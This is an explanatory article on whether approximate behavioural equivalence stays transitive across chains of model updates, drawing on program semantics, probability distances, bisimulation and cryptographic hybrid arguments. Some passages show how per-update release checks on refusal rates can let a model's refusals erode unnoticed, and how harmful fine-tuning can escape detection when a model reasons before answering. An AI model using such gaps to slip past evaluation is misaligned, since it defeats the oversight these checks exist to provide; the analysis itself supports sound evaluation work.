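# Whether approximate behavioural equivalence is transitive across chains of model updates

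## Behavioural equivalence, approximation and transitivity

Behavioural equivalence is a relation between two programs, or two AI models, that depends only on what they do, not how they are built. Programmers rely on it when they replace one piece of code with another, such as a slow sorting routine with a fast one that sorts every list the same way. Often the match is only approximate. A new version of a language model (a program trained on text that replies to prompts in ordinary language) rarely behaves exactly like the version it replaces, so its developer accepts a close match. Over many updates, these judgments form a chain in which version 1 is close to version 0, version 2 is close to version 1, and so on. Whether it follows that the latest version is close to the original depends on exactly what "close" means and on whether that relation has the property mathematicians call transitivity.

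### Relations and their properties

A relation either holds or fails for each ordered pair of things. It is reflexive if it holds between each thing and itself. It is symmetric if it holds between B and A whenever it holds between A and B, and transitive if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. "Is an ancestor of" is transitive but not symmetric. "Lives within a kilometre of" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. If three neighbours live 800 metres apart along a straight road, the first lives within a kilometre of the second, and the second within a kilometre of the third, but the first and third live 1,600 metres apart.

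A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation. It divides things into separate classes whose members are all related to each other. A tolerance relation is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. It produces overlapping neighbourhoods instead of separate classes. For example, the middle of the three houses on that road is a neighbour of both others, but the outer two are not neighbours of each other.

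Exact equality of outputs is clearly transitive. A program that computes x + x returns the same number for every x as one that computes 2 × x. If a third program, which shifts the binary digits of x one place to the left, agrees with the second for every x, it also agrees with the first. This holds for a chain of any length, because exact equality leaves no error to accumulate. In *Howe's method for higher-order languages*, Pitts (2011) says the transitivity of program equality is useful in practice because one can prove that P equals P′ by going through intermediate programs P1, ..., Pn and checking only neighbouring pairs. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, rely on the same reasoning when they apply dozens of small rewrites one after another.

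### Programs, types and contexts

In this setting, a program is a function that takes an input and either returns an output or runs forever. Its type describes which inputs it may take and which outputs it may return. For instance, a program of type int → int takes a whole number and returns a whole number. Types can nest, so a program can also take or return another program. A program of type (int → int) → int, for example, takes a program of type int → int as its input. Outputs that are themselves programs are harder to compare, because printing two functions side by side doesn't establish whether they are equal.

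The usual way to compare two pieces of code is to look at what happens when other code uses them. According to slides for the University of Washington's *CSE341* (2019), a course on programming languages, two functions are equivalent if they have the same observable behaviour however any program uses them. The slides apply this to everyday questions, such as whether a programmer can simplify some code, speed it up or add a feature without any visible change for outside clients. Ahmed (2023), in the lecture notes *OPLSS 2023*, uses the example of a stack, a store from which a program removes the most recently added item first. One programmer may build the stack from an array and another from a linked list. Code that uses the stack only through its interface should behave the same with either version.

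Contextual equivalence makes this idea exact. A context, written K[·], is a larger program with a hole in it, and K[M] is the complete program with M in the hole. Two programs are contextually equivalent if no context can tell them apart. Pitts points out in *Operationally-Based Theories of Program Equivalence* that the definition needs a precise account of how programs run and a decision about which results count as observable. Running time usually doesn't count, because if it did, no optimisation for speed would preserve equivalence.

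Ahmed (2006), in *Step-Indexed Syntactic Logical Relations for Recursive and Quantified Types*, observes only whether the complete program finishes with a value. M approximates M′ if, for every context K of a suitable type, K[M′] finishes whenever K[M] does, and the two are equivalent if each approximates the other. "Approximates" here does not refer to numerical closeness. Observing only whether programs finish can still distinguish programs that return different values, because a context can finish for one value and loop forever for another. Suppose M returns 3 and M′ returns 4. The context "if [·] equals 3, stop; otherwise loop forever" finishes with M in the hole but not with M′. Because of such contexts, in the example language that Pitts studies, it makes no difference whether one observes the exact number, the exact truth value or only whether the program finishes.

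One context is enough to prove that two programs differ. In Pitts's example, a context that takes the second element of a list returns 1 for [0, 1] and nothing for [0]. Proving that two programs are equivalent is much harder because the claim covers infinitely many contexts, so researchers use indirect methods such as logical relations, which relate programs type by type.

Transitivity, however, follows almost immediately from the definition. Suppose A and B are contextually equivalent, B and C are too, and K is any context that accepts all three.

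1. K[A] gives a certain result exactly when K[B] gives it, and K[B] gives it exactly when K[C] does.
2. So K[A] gives that result exactly when K[C] does, and since K could be any context, A and C are contextually equivalent.

The proof depends on both comparisons covering the same contexts and on "the same result" meaning exactly the same. The second line would not follow from the first if the tester of B and C had used different contexts from the tester of A and B, or if either had accepted merely similar results.

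### Model versions and updates

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt and usually draws from them at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A model version v is therefore a function from prompts to probability distributions over replies, where v(y | x) is the probability that v answers prompt x with reply y. Two versions v and w are exactly equivalent if v(y | x) = w(y | x) for every prompt x and every reply y. This is again equality, so it is transitive.

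Equivalence should not require the same reply on every run, because a model can fail to match itself and the relation would not even be reflexive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that repeated queries to a single version gave differing answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, which compares two independent samples from one unchanged model and checks that the measured difference is zero apart from noise.

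Evaluators cannot write out the distributions for all possible prompts, so they sample. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) runs each prompt twenty or thirty times on each of two models, gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b, to see how much the replies vary when nobody has changed the model. More often, an evaluator reduces the replies to a single rate, such as the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines to carry out. Kaplan measures it on 35 questions from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests, and counts each reply as either a refusal or compliance.

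An update is any change that turns one version into the next. The developer may retrain the model on new data, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set. The developer may also compress the model by storing its numerical parameters at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. An operator can change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, without changing the parameters. Any of these updates can alter the distribution over replies, sometimes on prompts that have little to do with the purpose of the change.

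Two versions of a model can behave similarly under one setting and clearly differently under another, so settings are part of the version too. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice with a varying share of subtly harmful content. With reasoning on, he could not distinguish the answers of models trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same models' answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

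Users do not always know that a model has been updated because, as Kaplan notes, providers change models under unchanged names. Behaviour may change even when the name and parameters are fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents such a change under a Claude model identifier that Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot. One component of the measured bias halved while a closely related component stayed the same. The paper points to the serving layer, the software that runs the model and that no user setting controls. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a weaker case, in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper tentatively attributes the failure to a silent change in the infrastructure, but the trial was small and manual, and ordinary variation between runs could explain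 a single failure.

### Neighbour comparisons and the distance they permit

In a chain of versions v0, v1, ..., vn, the developer makes each version from the one before. A neighbour comparison tests a new version against its immediate predecessor. An anchored comparison tests it against a fixed earlier version, usually v0. Drift is the difference in behaviour between v0 and the current version.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for evaluating deployed language-model systems, uses a neighbour comparison. It measures change as the share of requests whose outcome differs between version t and version t + 1. The choice of outcome categories matters a good deal because, if "answered" is one category, a correct answer that becomes a wrong one counts as no change.

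In such chains, it is easy to confuse whether the comparison relation is transitive with how far vn can lie from v0 when every neighbour comparison passes. Transitivity is a yes-or-no property of the relation. The distance from v0 to vn is a matter of degree, and its size is usually what matters to anyone responsible for the model.

Suppose a developer accepts an update if the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests changes by at most one percentage point. The original version refuses 98% of them, and each of the next twenty updates lowers the rate by one point.

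| Version | Refusal rate | Change from previous version | Change from v0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 98% | – | – |
| v1 | 97% | 1 point | 1 point |
| v2 | 96% | 1 point | 2 points |
| v10 | 88% | 1 point | 10 points |
| v20 | 78% | 1 point | 20 points |

All twenty updates pass, although the original model carried out 2 harmful requests in every 100 and the latest carries out 22. There were no errors in measuring or in applying the rule, and each report that "the new version is within one point of the old" was true. An anchored comparison, which tests each version against the original, would have passed v1 and rejected v2 with the same tolerance.

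Versions v0, v1 and v2 are enough to prove that "differs by at most one point" is not transitive, though a two-point difference may worry nobody. The loss reaches twenty points because the chain is long and every step went the same way. Real evaluators also do not know the rates exactly. Kaplan reports that his method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, and a one-point step is smaller than that.

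A relation that is not transitive does not guarantee drift. If the refusal rate alternated between 98% and 97% with each update, it would be back where it started after twenty updates. Measured changes do sometimes reverse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses a statistical test of whether scoring agreement stayed equivalent across each of five version changes in models that grade essays. None of the five passed, but the changes had no common direction. Agreement rose by roughly 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. Twenty steps in one direction is the most drift the rule permits, and actual drift may be smaller.

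Transitivity does not guarantee that drift is small. For deterministic programs, "gives the same verdict on these 500 test questions" is an equivalence relation, so if each version matches the one before it on this test, vn gives the same 500 verdicts as v0. The two may still disagree on every other question.

### Several meanings of "approximate"

The word "approximate" covers several different weakenings of exact equivalence. Much of the confusion about chains of updates comes from treating them as one.

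The most familiar form of approximate equivalence uses a numerical tolerance: two versions count as equivalent if some measured difference between them is at most ε. Transitivity fails because small differences can add up, though the triangle inequality limits their total.

In programming language theory, an approximation can instead limit the length of the computation. Ahmed uses relations that carry a number k, the step index, and a claim at index k concerns only computations of fewer than k steps. No measured gap accumulates here. Ahmed found that the expected proof of transitivity failed for an earlier relation of this kind, but she could not find a counterexample either. Whether that relation is transitive was therefore an open problem when she wrote, unlike in the refusal example, where three versions settle the question.

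Evaluators can also approximate equivalence by testing only the contexts they have time to try, or a few hundred prompts, instead of all of them. If the tests stay fixed and the results must match exactly, the relation remains transitive, but the versions may still differ in behaviour the tests don't cover. If evaluators change the tests between updates, the relation may no longer be transitive, because v0 and v1 may have matched on one set of tests and v1 and v2 on another.

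A single release rule can combine these weakenings. A developer might run 500 prompts, cut off each reply after a set length and accept a loss of two points. Lowering the tolerance would reduce the drift permitted on those prompts, but the rule would still not check text after the cut-off or replies to prompts outside the set.

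## Fixed tolerances and why they add up

To accept two models as equivalent when they differ by at most ε, a developer needs a way to measure the difference. Let d(A, B) be the measured distance between A and B. If d(A, A) is always 0 and d(A, B) always equals d(B, A), then "within ε" is reflexive and symmetric, which makes it a tolerance relation. Most distances also obey the triangle inequality:

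d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

On a map, this means that travelling from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. In a chain of models, it means that if v0 and v1 differ by at most ε, and so do v1 and v2, then v0 and v2 differ by at most 2ε. Each further update adds at most ε, so d(v0, vn) ≤ nε after n updates.

Mathematicians call a distance with these properties a pseudometric. Unlike a metric, it allows different things to be at distance zero, which suits behavioural comparisons because they ignore how a program is built. Being at distance zero is a transitive relation, since 0 + 0 = 0. For any tolerance above zero, two distances within the tolerance can add up to more than it, so the relation may not be transitive.

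### Total variation distance

For models that reply at random, a common choice of d is total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all sets of possible replies, between the two models' probabilities of producing a reply in the set. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for single replies.

Suppose a company asks a model whether to approve a payment. Version v replies "yes" with probability 0.70, "no" with probability 0.20 and "ask a manager" with probability 0.10. For version w, the probabilities are 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. The differences are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, and half their sum is 0.05. So for any set of replies, the two versions' probabilities of giving a reply in that set differ by at most five percentage points.

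The bound nε is tight, meaning no smaller bound holds for every chain. If each update moves another 0.05 of probability from "yes" to "no", ten updates lower the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.20, and v0 and v10 are 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 apart. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so after 1/ε updates any distance is consistent with the bound. With a tolerance of 0.01, a hundred accepted updates can turn a model that always approves the payment into one that never does.

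A model answers many prompts, so the developer has to combine the distances for single prompts into one number. Both the largest distance and the average obey the triangle inequality, but limits on them allow different changes. Suppose the test has 500 prompts and the developer limits the average distance to 0.002. An update that completely replaces the model's answer to one prompt and leaves the other 499 unchanged has an average distance of 1/500 = 0.002, so it passes. After 500 such updates, the model may answer every prompt differently from v0. A limit on the largest distance would have rejected the first of these updates, though it would allow one update to make small shifts on all 500 prompts.

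### Making closeness transitive by force

The transitive closure of a relation is the smallest transitive relation that contains it. If A is close to B and B is close to C, the closure also counts A and C as equivalent. This makes closeness between models transitive, but the result is useless because it relates every model to every other.

The proof starts from any two models v and w, however different. For a number t between 0 and 1, let u(t) be the model that answers each prompt using w with probability t and v otherwise, so u(0) is v and u(1) is w. The total variation distance between u(s) and u(t) on any prompt is |s − t| times the distance between v and w there, so it is at most |s − t|.

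1. Choose a whole number n of at least 1/ε, and line up the models u(0), u(1/n), u(2/n), ..., u(1). Neighbours in this line are within ε of each other.
2. Any transitive relation that accepts all pairs within ε accepts u(0) with u(1/n) and u(1/n) with u(2/n), so it accepts u(0) with u(2/n). Repeating the step n − 1 times shows that it accepts v with w.

A transitive relation on models that accepts every difference up to ε must therefore accept every pair of models. The argument works only if the intermediate models are available. If a developer had only a few models, in two groups more than ε apart, the transitive closure would keep the groups separate. But the blended models in the proof are easy to build, since a program can flip a weighted coin and pass each prompt to v or w.

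### Sorting models into bins

Another way to get a transitive relation is to sort models into bins and call two models equivalent if they share a bin. For example, a developer might round each model's refusal rate to the nearest 5%. This equivalence relation limits drift in the measured rate, because if every version shares a bin with its predecessor, the whole chain stays in v0's bin, which is five percentage points wide.

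The rule can separate two models whose refusal counts differ by only one if their rates fall on opposite sides of a bin edge. With 500 test prompts, a model that refuses 437 has a rate of 0.874, which rounds to 0.85, while a model that refuses 438 has a rate of 0.876, which rounds to 0.90. A model that refuses 462 has a rate of 0.924, which also rounds to 0.90, so the rule groups it with the model at 0.876 despite a gap of 24 refusals. If a model is close to an edge, random variation between test runs can change its bin even without an update.

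Moving the bin edges only changes which models have this problem. The proof above also applies to rates between 0 and 1, because they form a continuous range. If a sorting rule kept all pairs of rates within some positive ε together, it would put every rate in one bin. Any rule with at least two bins must therefore separate some pairs that are arbitrarily close.

Another option is to group models around chosen representatives. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, study an agent that predicts another agent by keeping many candidate models of it. To save computation, their method skips any candidate whose beliefs about the world are within ε of a representative's. By the triangle inequality, two candidates with the same representative have beliefs at most 2ε apart, however large the group. If each candidate only had to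 be close to the last one added, the spread could grow with the size of the group. The grouping still depends on the choice of representatives, and Zeng and Doshi treat it as an approximation because models with similar beliefs tend to behave alike but may not.

### The sorites paradox and semiorders

The sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about vague words, follows the same pattern. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but someone who accepts that for every grain ends up calling a single grain a heap.

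The same problem arises in economics, where preference theory usually takes indifference to be transitive. The psychologist Duncan Luce gave a counterexample. Suzuki (2010) quotes it in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* and connects it to the sorites paradox. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

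Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, accepted that indifference is sometimes intransitive and set out axioms for semiorders, which describe preferences with a threshold. Scott and Suppes later proved that a preference over a finite set of options is a semiorder exactly when one can give each option x a number u(x) such that x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. The threshold δ is the just noticeable difference. Two options count as indifferent when their numbers differ by at most δ, so indifference is again a tolerance relation.

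The relation "noticeably better" is transitive, even though "not noticeably different" is not. If x beats y by more than δ and y beats z by more than δ, then x beats z by more than 2δ.

In a semiorder, comparing two options with a third can also reveal a difference that a direct comparison misses. If three model versions have refusal rates of 98%, 97% and 96% and the threshold is one point, the first two pass as equal when compared directly. But the first exceeds the third by more than the threshold and the second does not, so the first must have a higher rate than the second.

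### A divergence without the triangle inequality

Some measures of difference don't even guarantee the nε bound. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which developers often use during training to penalise a model for moving away from its starting version. For distributions P and Q over replies y, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

where the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, as here. It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, so it looks like a distance. But D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ, so "within ε" need not even be symmetric.

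The triangle inequality fails for three models that answer one prompt with "yes" or "no". The first answers "yes" with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.01.

| Comparison | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 0.51 nats | 0.40 |
| Second to third | 0.14 nats | 0.09 |
| First to third | 1.61 nats | 0.49 |

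The two divergences add up to about 0.66 nats, while the direct value is 1.61, even though the total variation distances add up exactly. The divergences fall short because each one weights a change by how often the model on the left gives that reply. "Yes" becomes ten times rarer from the second model to the third, but this adds little to the divergence because the second model says "yes" only a tenth of the time. The first model says "yes" half the time, so the same drop gets five times the weight when the divergence is measured from the first model.

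More extreme probabilities widen the gap. If the second model outputs "yes" with probability 0.001 and the third with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the two steps are about 2.76 and 0.22 nats, but the direct value from the first model to the third is about 114 nats. No fixed multiple of the sum bounds the direct value in all cases.

A developer who has only divergences can still bound the drift by converting them to total variation distances. Under Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two models with divergence D is at most √(D/2). If every update has a divergence of at most D, the total variation distance between v0 and vn is at most n√(D/2). For D = 0.0002 nats, each update moves the model by at most 0.01, and twenty updates move it by at most 0.20. This bound applies only to total variation distance, and the divergence between v0 and v20 may be much larger than twenty times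 0.0002 nats.

### Approximate bisimulation

The models discussed so far give one reply to one prompt, but many systems move through a series of states, choosing each next state at random. Computer scientists describe these systems as labelled Markov chains, in which every state has a visible label and a probability of moving to each state. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states.

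Bisimilarity is transitive, but changing one probability by a tiny amount can make two bisimilar states non-bisimilar. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) calls this a serious drawback, because the probabilities usually come from experiments and are only approximate. Giacalone and colleagues proposed replacing the yes-or-no relation with a behavioural pseudometric, which gives every pair of states a number between 0 and 1 (*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, 2026).

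Desharnais and co-authors relaxed the relation itself. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, compare their version, ε-bisimulation, with several others. A reflexive and symmetric relation R is an ε-bisimulation if any related states s and t have the same label and, for every set A of states,

P(s moves into A) ≤ P(t moves into R(A)) + ε,

where R(A) contains every state related to some member of A. Wherever s can go, t can go somewhere related, with a probability at most ε lower. Two states are ε-bisimilar if some ε-bisimulation relates them.

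ε-bisimilarity is additive, meaning that if s and t are ε₁-bisimilar and t and u are ε₂-bisimilar, then s and u are (ε₁ + ε₂)-bisimilar. This follows from applying the definition twice. For any set of states A, the probability that s moves into A is at most ε₁ more than the probability that t moves into the states related to A. The probability for t is at most ε₂ more than the probability that u moves into the states related to those.

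Additivity is weaker than transitivity. Spork and colleagues give a chain of states s0, ..., sn in which each state is 1/n-bisimilar to the next. However, s0 never moves to a certain labelled state and sn always does, so the two behave completely differently.

Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, defines the distance between two states as the smallest ε (strictly, the infimum) for which they are ε-bisimilar. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality because ε-bisimilarity is additive. She contrasts it with the more widely studied distance based on the Kantorovich metric, another way to compare distributions, using the example of a channel that loses each message with probability ε. The channel's ε-distance from a perfect channel is ε, but its Kantorovich distance is 1 if later events are not discounted, because the chance of sending n messages in a row without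 loss is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. Both distances are pseudometrics, so tolerances add up in both. But a rule based on the undiscounted Kantorovich distance would reject the first update that made a perfect channel lose messages, however rarely.

A small ε-distance allows large differences over long runs. Spork and colleagues report a result by Bian and Abate that if two states are ε-bisimilar, their probabilities of producing any given set of label sequences over k moves differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 moves, the bound is about 9.5 percentage points. Ten updates of this size can add up to an ε-distance of 0.01, which raises the bound over 100 moves to about 63 points.

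Not all approximate bisimulations are additive, but the paper finds that ε-bisimulation is, along with a version that checks only the first n moves and a "weak" version that ignores moves between states with the same label. It finds the same for ε-APB, a looser relation that compares probabilities only for sets closed under the relation, meaning sets that contain everything related to their members. An additive relation isn't necessarily sensible, though. ε-APB can relate two states that behave completely differently, because a row of states, each nearly matching the next, can form a closed set even if its ends have nothing in common.

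Other versions require each relation R to be an equivalence. Researchers want this because they can then merge each class into a single state and get a smaller system that is easier to verify. The requirement has several costs:

- It doesn't make "related by some such R" transitive. One equivalence may join s with t and another may join t with u, while no permitted equivalence joins all three.
- The tolerances no longer add up. System M may be within ε of system N, while a system exactly bisimilar to M is not. The verdict then depends on how a system is built as well as on what it does.
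- Deciding whether two finite systems are related becomes NP-complete for three of these versions, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Algorithms for ordinary ε-bisimilarity run in polynomial time.

### Computational indistinguishability

Cryptographers treat one approximate relation, indistinguishability, as transitive. They compare two random sources, such as a truly random string and the output of a generator that imitates one. A distinguisher is an algorithm that takes a sample and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 on the two sources. Reyzin (2019), in *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability*, calls two sources (t, ε)-indistinguishable if no algorithm that runs for at most time t has an advantage above ε. Without the time limit, the best possible advantage on one sample would be the total variation distance between the sources.

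Reyzin's notes prove a version of transitivity in which the time limit and the bound on the distinguisher's advantage can both change. If L1 and L2 are (t, ε)-indistinguishable, and L2 and L3 are (s, δ)-indistinguishable, then L1 and L3 are (min(t, s), ε + δ)-indistinguishable. The advantage bounds add by the triangle inequality. The new time limit is the smaller of the two because both bounds must apply to the same distinguisher.

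Longer chains lead to the hybrid argument. Malkin and Kang (2014), in *Hybrid Arguments*, recommend it when no single assumption leads directly from one source to the other. The cryptographer invents intermediate sources, called hybrids, H0, H1, ..., Hn, where H0 and Hn are the two sources of interest. Let pᵢ be the probability that a given distinguisher answers 1 on Hᵢ. Then

p₀ − pₙ = (p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + ... + (pₙ₋₁ − pₙ).

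If each bracket is at most ε in size, the total is at most nε. Cryptographers usually use the contrapositive. Lin, Kornilov and Liu (2024) show in *Hybrids and PRGs* that a distinguisher with advantage ε between the ends must have an advantage of at least ε/n for some neighbouring pair. The prover may not know which pair, so *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) picks a neighbouring pair at random and gets an average advantage of ε/n, the same factor-of-n loss.

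Steps that change nothing observable add nothing to the total difference. In Reyzin's example, a proof about an encryption scheme uses the lemma seven times. Five of the steps replace a program with an exactly equivalent one. The other two replace true randomness with a generator's output or the reverse, and each adds ε, so the final advantage is 2ε instead of 7ε.

The factor n matters little because cryptographers can make ε extremely small. A chain of 2²⁰ steps, about a million, with an advantage of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ per step gives a total of at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The general theory requires the advantage to be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/kᶜ for every fixed power c as the key length k grows. A polynomial number of steps multiplied by one negligible bound is still negligible, so the relation still holds between the two ends of a chain of polynomial length.

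However, all steps must share that bound. Suppose that step i has an advantage of 1 when the key length is exactly i, and 0 otherwise. Each step's advantage is negligible, since it is zero for all keys longer than i. But a chain of k steps at key length k includes step k, so its ends may be completely distinguishable.

Developers of language models can't make the change from each update negligible by increasing a key length, as cryptographers can. To keep the total change in refusal rate over twenty updates within one percentage point, a developer would have to hold each update to 0.05 points. For a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests, the developer would need about 157,000 independent replies from each version just to reduce the standard error of the measured difference to 0.05 points.

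## Where the proof of transitivity breaks for untyped step-indexed relations

Transitivity can be in doubt even when there are no tolerances to add up. One example is the step-indexed relation for which Ahmed could not complete the expected proof. Understanding where that proof fails requires knowing why the relation counts steps and which program's steps it counts.

### Why recursive types need a step count

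A logical relation relates programs type by type. At type bool, two values are related if both are true or both are false. Two pairs are related if their corresponding components are. Two functions of type σ → τ are related if they turn related inputs of type σ into related results of type τ. Each rule refers only to smaller types, so the definition eventually ends at simple types such as bool.

Recursive types are defined in terms of themselves, which breaks this pattern. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list of numbers. One can still compare two lists item by item, because the remaining lists keep getting shorter. The type D = μα. α → bool is harder, because it contains functions that take an input of type D and return a truth value. To decide whether two such functions are related, one must already know which inputs of type D are related. Unfolding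 the definition doesn't help, because D → bool is a larger type than D.

Recursive types also let programs run forever. We write λx. e for the function that takes x and returns e. The function λx. x x applies its input to itself, so it needs a type whose members accept members of the same type. Applying this function to itself reproduces the same expression at every step, so the program never finishes.

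*An Indexed Model of Recursive Types for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and McAllester, 2000) replaced induction on types with induction on the number of steps left to run. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is harmless, and the host computer checks the proof before running the program. Earlier treatments of recursive types relied on large bodies of mathematics that someone would have had to write out in a form a machine could check, and counting steps needs much less of it.

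Dreyer, Ahmed and Birkedal (2011), in *Logical Step-Indexed Logical Relations*, compare the step index to a clock that runs down. A program belongs to a type for k steps if nobody can show otherwise within k steps, and it truly belongs to the type if this holds for every k. Appel and McAllester give the example of (λx. x) 0, which takes one step to become 0. It passes as a function from integers to integers at index 1, because the clock stops before the 0 appears, but fails at index 2.

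### The definitions

Appel and McAllester extended their model of single programs to a relation between pairs of programs, to show, for instance, that a compiler optimisation had preserved a program's behaviour. The rules below follow Ahmed's version of that relation, without the typing requirement she later added. In these rules, k is the step index.

- **Truth values** are related for k steps if they are equal.
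- **Pairs** are related for k steps if their corresponding components are.
- **Functions** λx. e and λx. e′ are related for k steps if, for every j < k and all inputs v and v′ related for j steps, e with v in place of x and e′ with v′ in place of x are related computations for j steps.
- **Values of a recursive type** are related for k steps if, for every j < k, their contents are related for j steps at the unfolded type.
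- **Computations** e and e′ are related for k steps if, whenever e finishes in j < k steps with a result r, e′ also finishes, after any number of steps, with a result r′ that is related to r for the remaining k − j steps.

A computation also counts as finished if it gets stuck on a meaningless operation, such as using "true" as a function. A stuck expression is not related to anything.

The circular definition of D now terminates. Whether two values are related at D for 5 steps depends on whether their contents are related for at most 4 steps, which depends on whether inputs of type D are related for at most 3. Whether those inputs are related depends in turn on inputs of type D for at most 1 step, and after that there is nothing left to check.

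In the rule for computations, the index k limits the steps of e, on the left, but not those of e′, on the right. At k = 5, if e finishes in 2 steps, e′ may take 40. If e needs 5 steps or more, the rule does not constrain e′. The steps of e′ are not limited because programmers want to count a slow program and its faster replacement as equivalent.

Ahmed also compares open programs, which contain variables whose values the surrounding code must supply, such as x in "if x then false else true". A closed program has no such variables. For open programs, A ≤ B means that for every k and all inputs related for k steps, A with the left-hand inputs and B with the right-hand inputs are related computations for k steps. A and B are logically equivalent if A ≤ B and B ≤ A.

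Dreyer and colleagues explain that functions related for every k must turn inputs related for n steps into results related for n steps, whatever n is. This is a stronger condition than turning inputs related at every index into results related at every index. A proof about such functions therefore cannot assume that the inputs match at every index, since they may match for only five steps, for example.

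### A single index is not enough

At a fixed index, the relation is clearly not transitive, as *Graduality from Embedding-projection Pairs (Extended Version)* points out for step-indexed relations in general. Consider three closed programs at k = 5:

| Program | Steps to finish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | true |
| B | 40 | true |
| C | 40 | false |

A and B are related because A returns true after 2 steps, which is under the limit of 5, and B eventually returns true as well. B and C are related because neither finishes in fewer than 5 steps. But A and C are not related, because A returns true and C returns false.

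The full relation must hold at every index, so this does not show that it fails to be transitive. At k = 41, B finishes in time and C returns a different value, so B and C are no longer related. *Graduality from Embedding-projection Pairs (Extended Version)* (2018) describes a "half-indexed" form of transitivity that can hold for one-way relations. If A is related to B for k steps, and B is related to C for every number of steps, then A is related to C for k steps. The prover can use any index needed for B and C, while the index for A and B stays fixed.

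### Ahmed's attempted proof

Ahmed tried to prove that if A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C. Suppose each program has one free variable, and let A[u] be A with that variable replaced by the value u. The proof begins as follows.

1. Choose any index k and any inputs u and u′ that are related for k steps. Let k = 5.
2. Suppose A[u] finishes in j < k steps with a result r₁. Let j = 2. The goal is to show that C[u′] finishes with a result related to r₁ for the remaining 3 steps.
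3. Apply A ≤ B at index 5 to the inputs u and u′. This shows that B[u′] finishes in some number of steps, i, with a result r₂ related to r₁ for 3 steps. Since the index does not limit the right-hand program, i may be larger than k. Let i = 40.
4. Apply B ≤ C to get from B[u′] to C[u′]. To do this, the prover must choose an index and a pair of inputs related for that many steps.

Ahmed considers two choices for the last step, and both get stuck.

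One option is to keep index 5 and the inputs u and u′. Step 1 allows this, but it compares B[u] with C[u′], while step 3 showed only that B[u′] finishes. Index 5 is also too small, because at that index the comparison constrains C only if the program on the left finishes in fewer than 5 steps, and B[u′] took 40.

The other choice, index i + 1 = 41 with u′ as the input on both sides, would solve both problems. B[u′] finishes in 40 steps, which is fewer than 41, so C[u′] would have to finish with a related result. But the prover may use this pair only if u′ is related to itself for 41 steps, and step 1 establishes only that u is related to u′ for 5 steps.

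A value on the right-hand side may not be related to itself. At type bool → bool, let u be a function that runs forever on every input, and let u′ be λy. true true, which gets stuck as soon as it is called. Then u and u′ are related at every index, because u never finishes and so the rule places no condition on u′. But u′ is not related to itself at index 41, because a stuck expression is not related to anything.

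This example blocks a step of the proof but isn't a counterexample to transitivity. Suppose the three programs return truth values. B[u′] finishes properly, so B can't have called u′, and B[u] also finishes in 40 steps. Since u and u′ are related at every index, the prover can apply B ≤ C to them at index 41 and conclude that C[u′] finishes with the same truth value. A counterexample would need inputs that match for long enough to satisfy A ≤ B but then differ in a way that affects C and not B.

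### What the failed proof leaves open

Ahmed notes that the proof can be completed if A, B and C are closed. For example, if they return truth values, there are no inputs to match, so the prover can choose index 41 for B ≤ C. B finishes in 40 steps with the same truth value as A, so C must also finish with that value.

Her remark is harder to interpret for closed programs that return functions. By the definitions above, a ≤ b holds for open programs with one variable x exactly when λx. a ≤ λx. b holds for the closed functions, so a proof of transitivity for closed programs of every type would also cover open programs. The remark seems reliable only for results that contain no functions, such as truth values or pairs of them.

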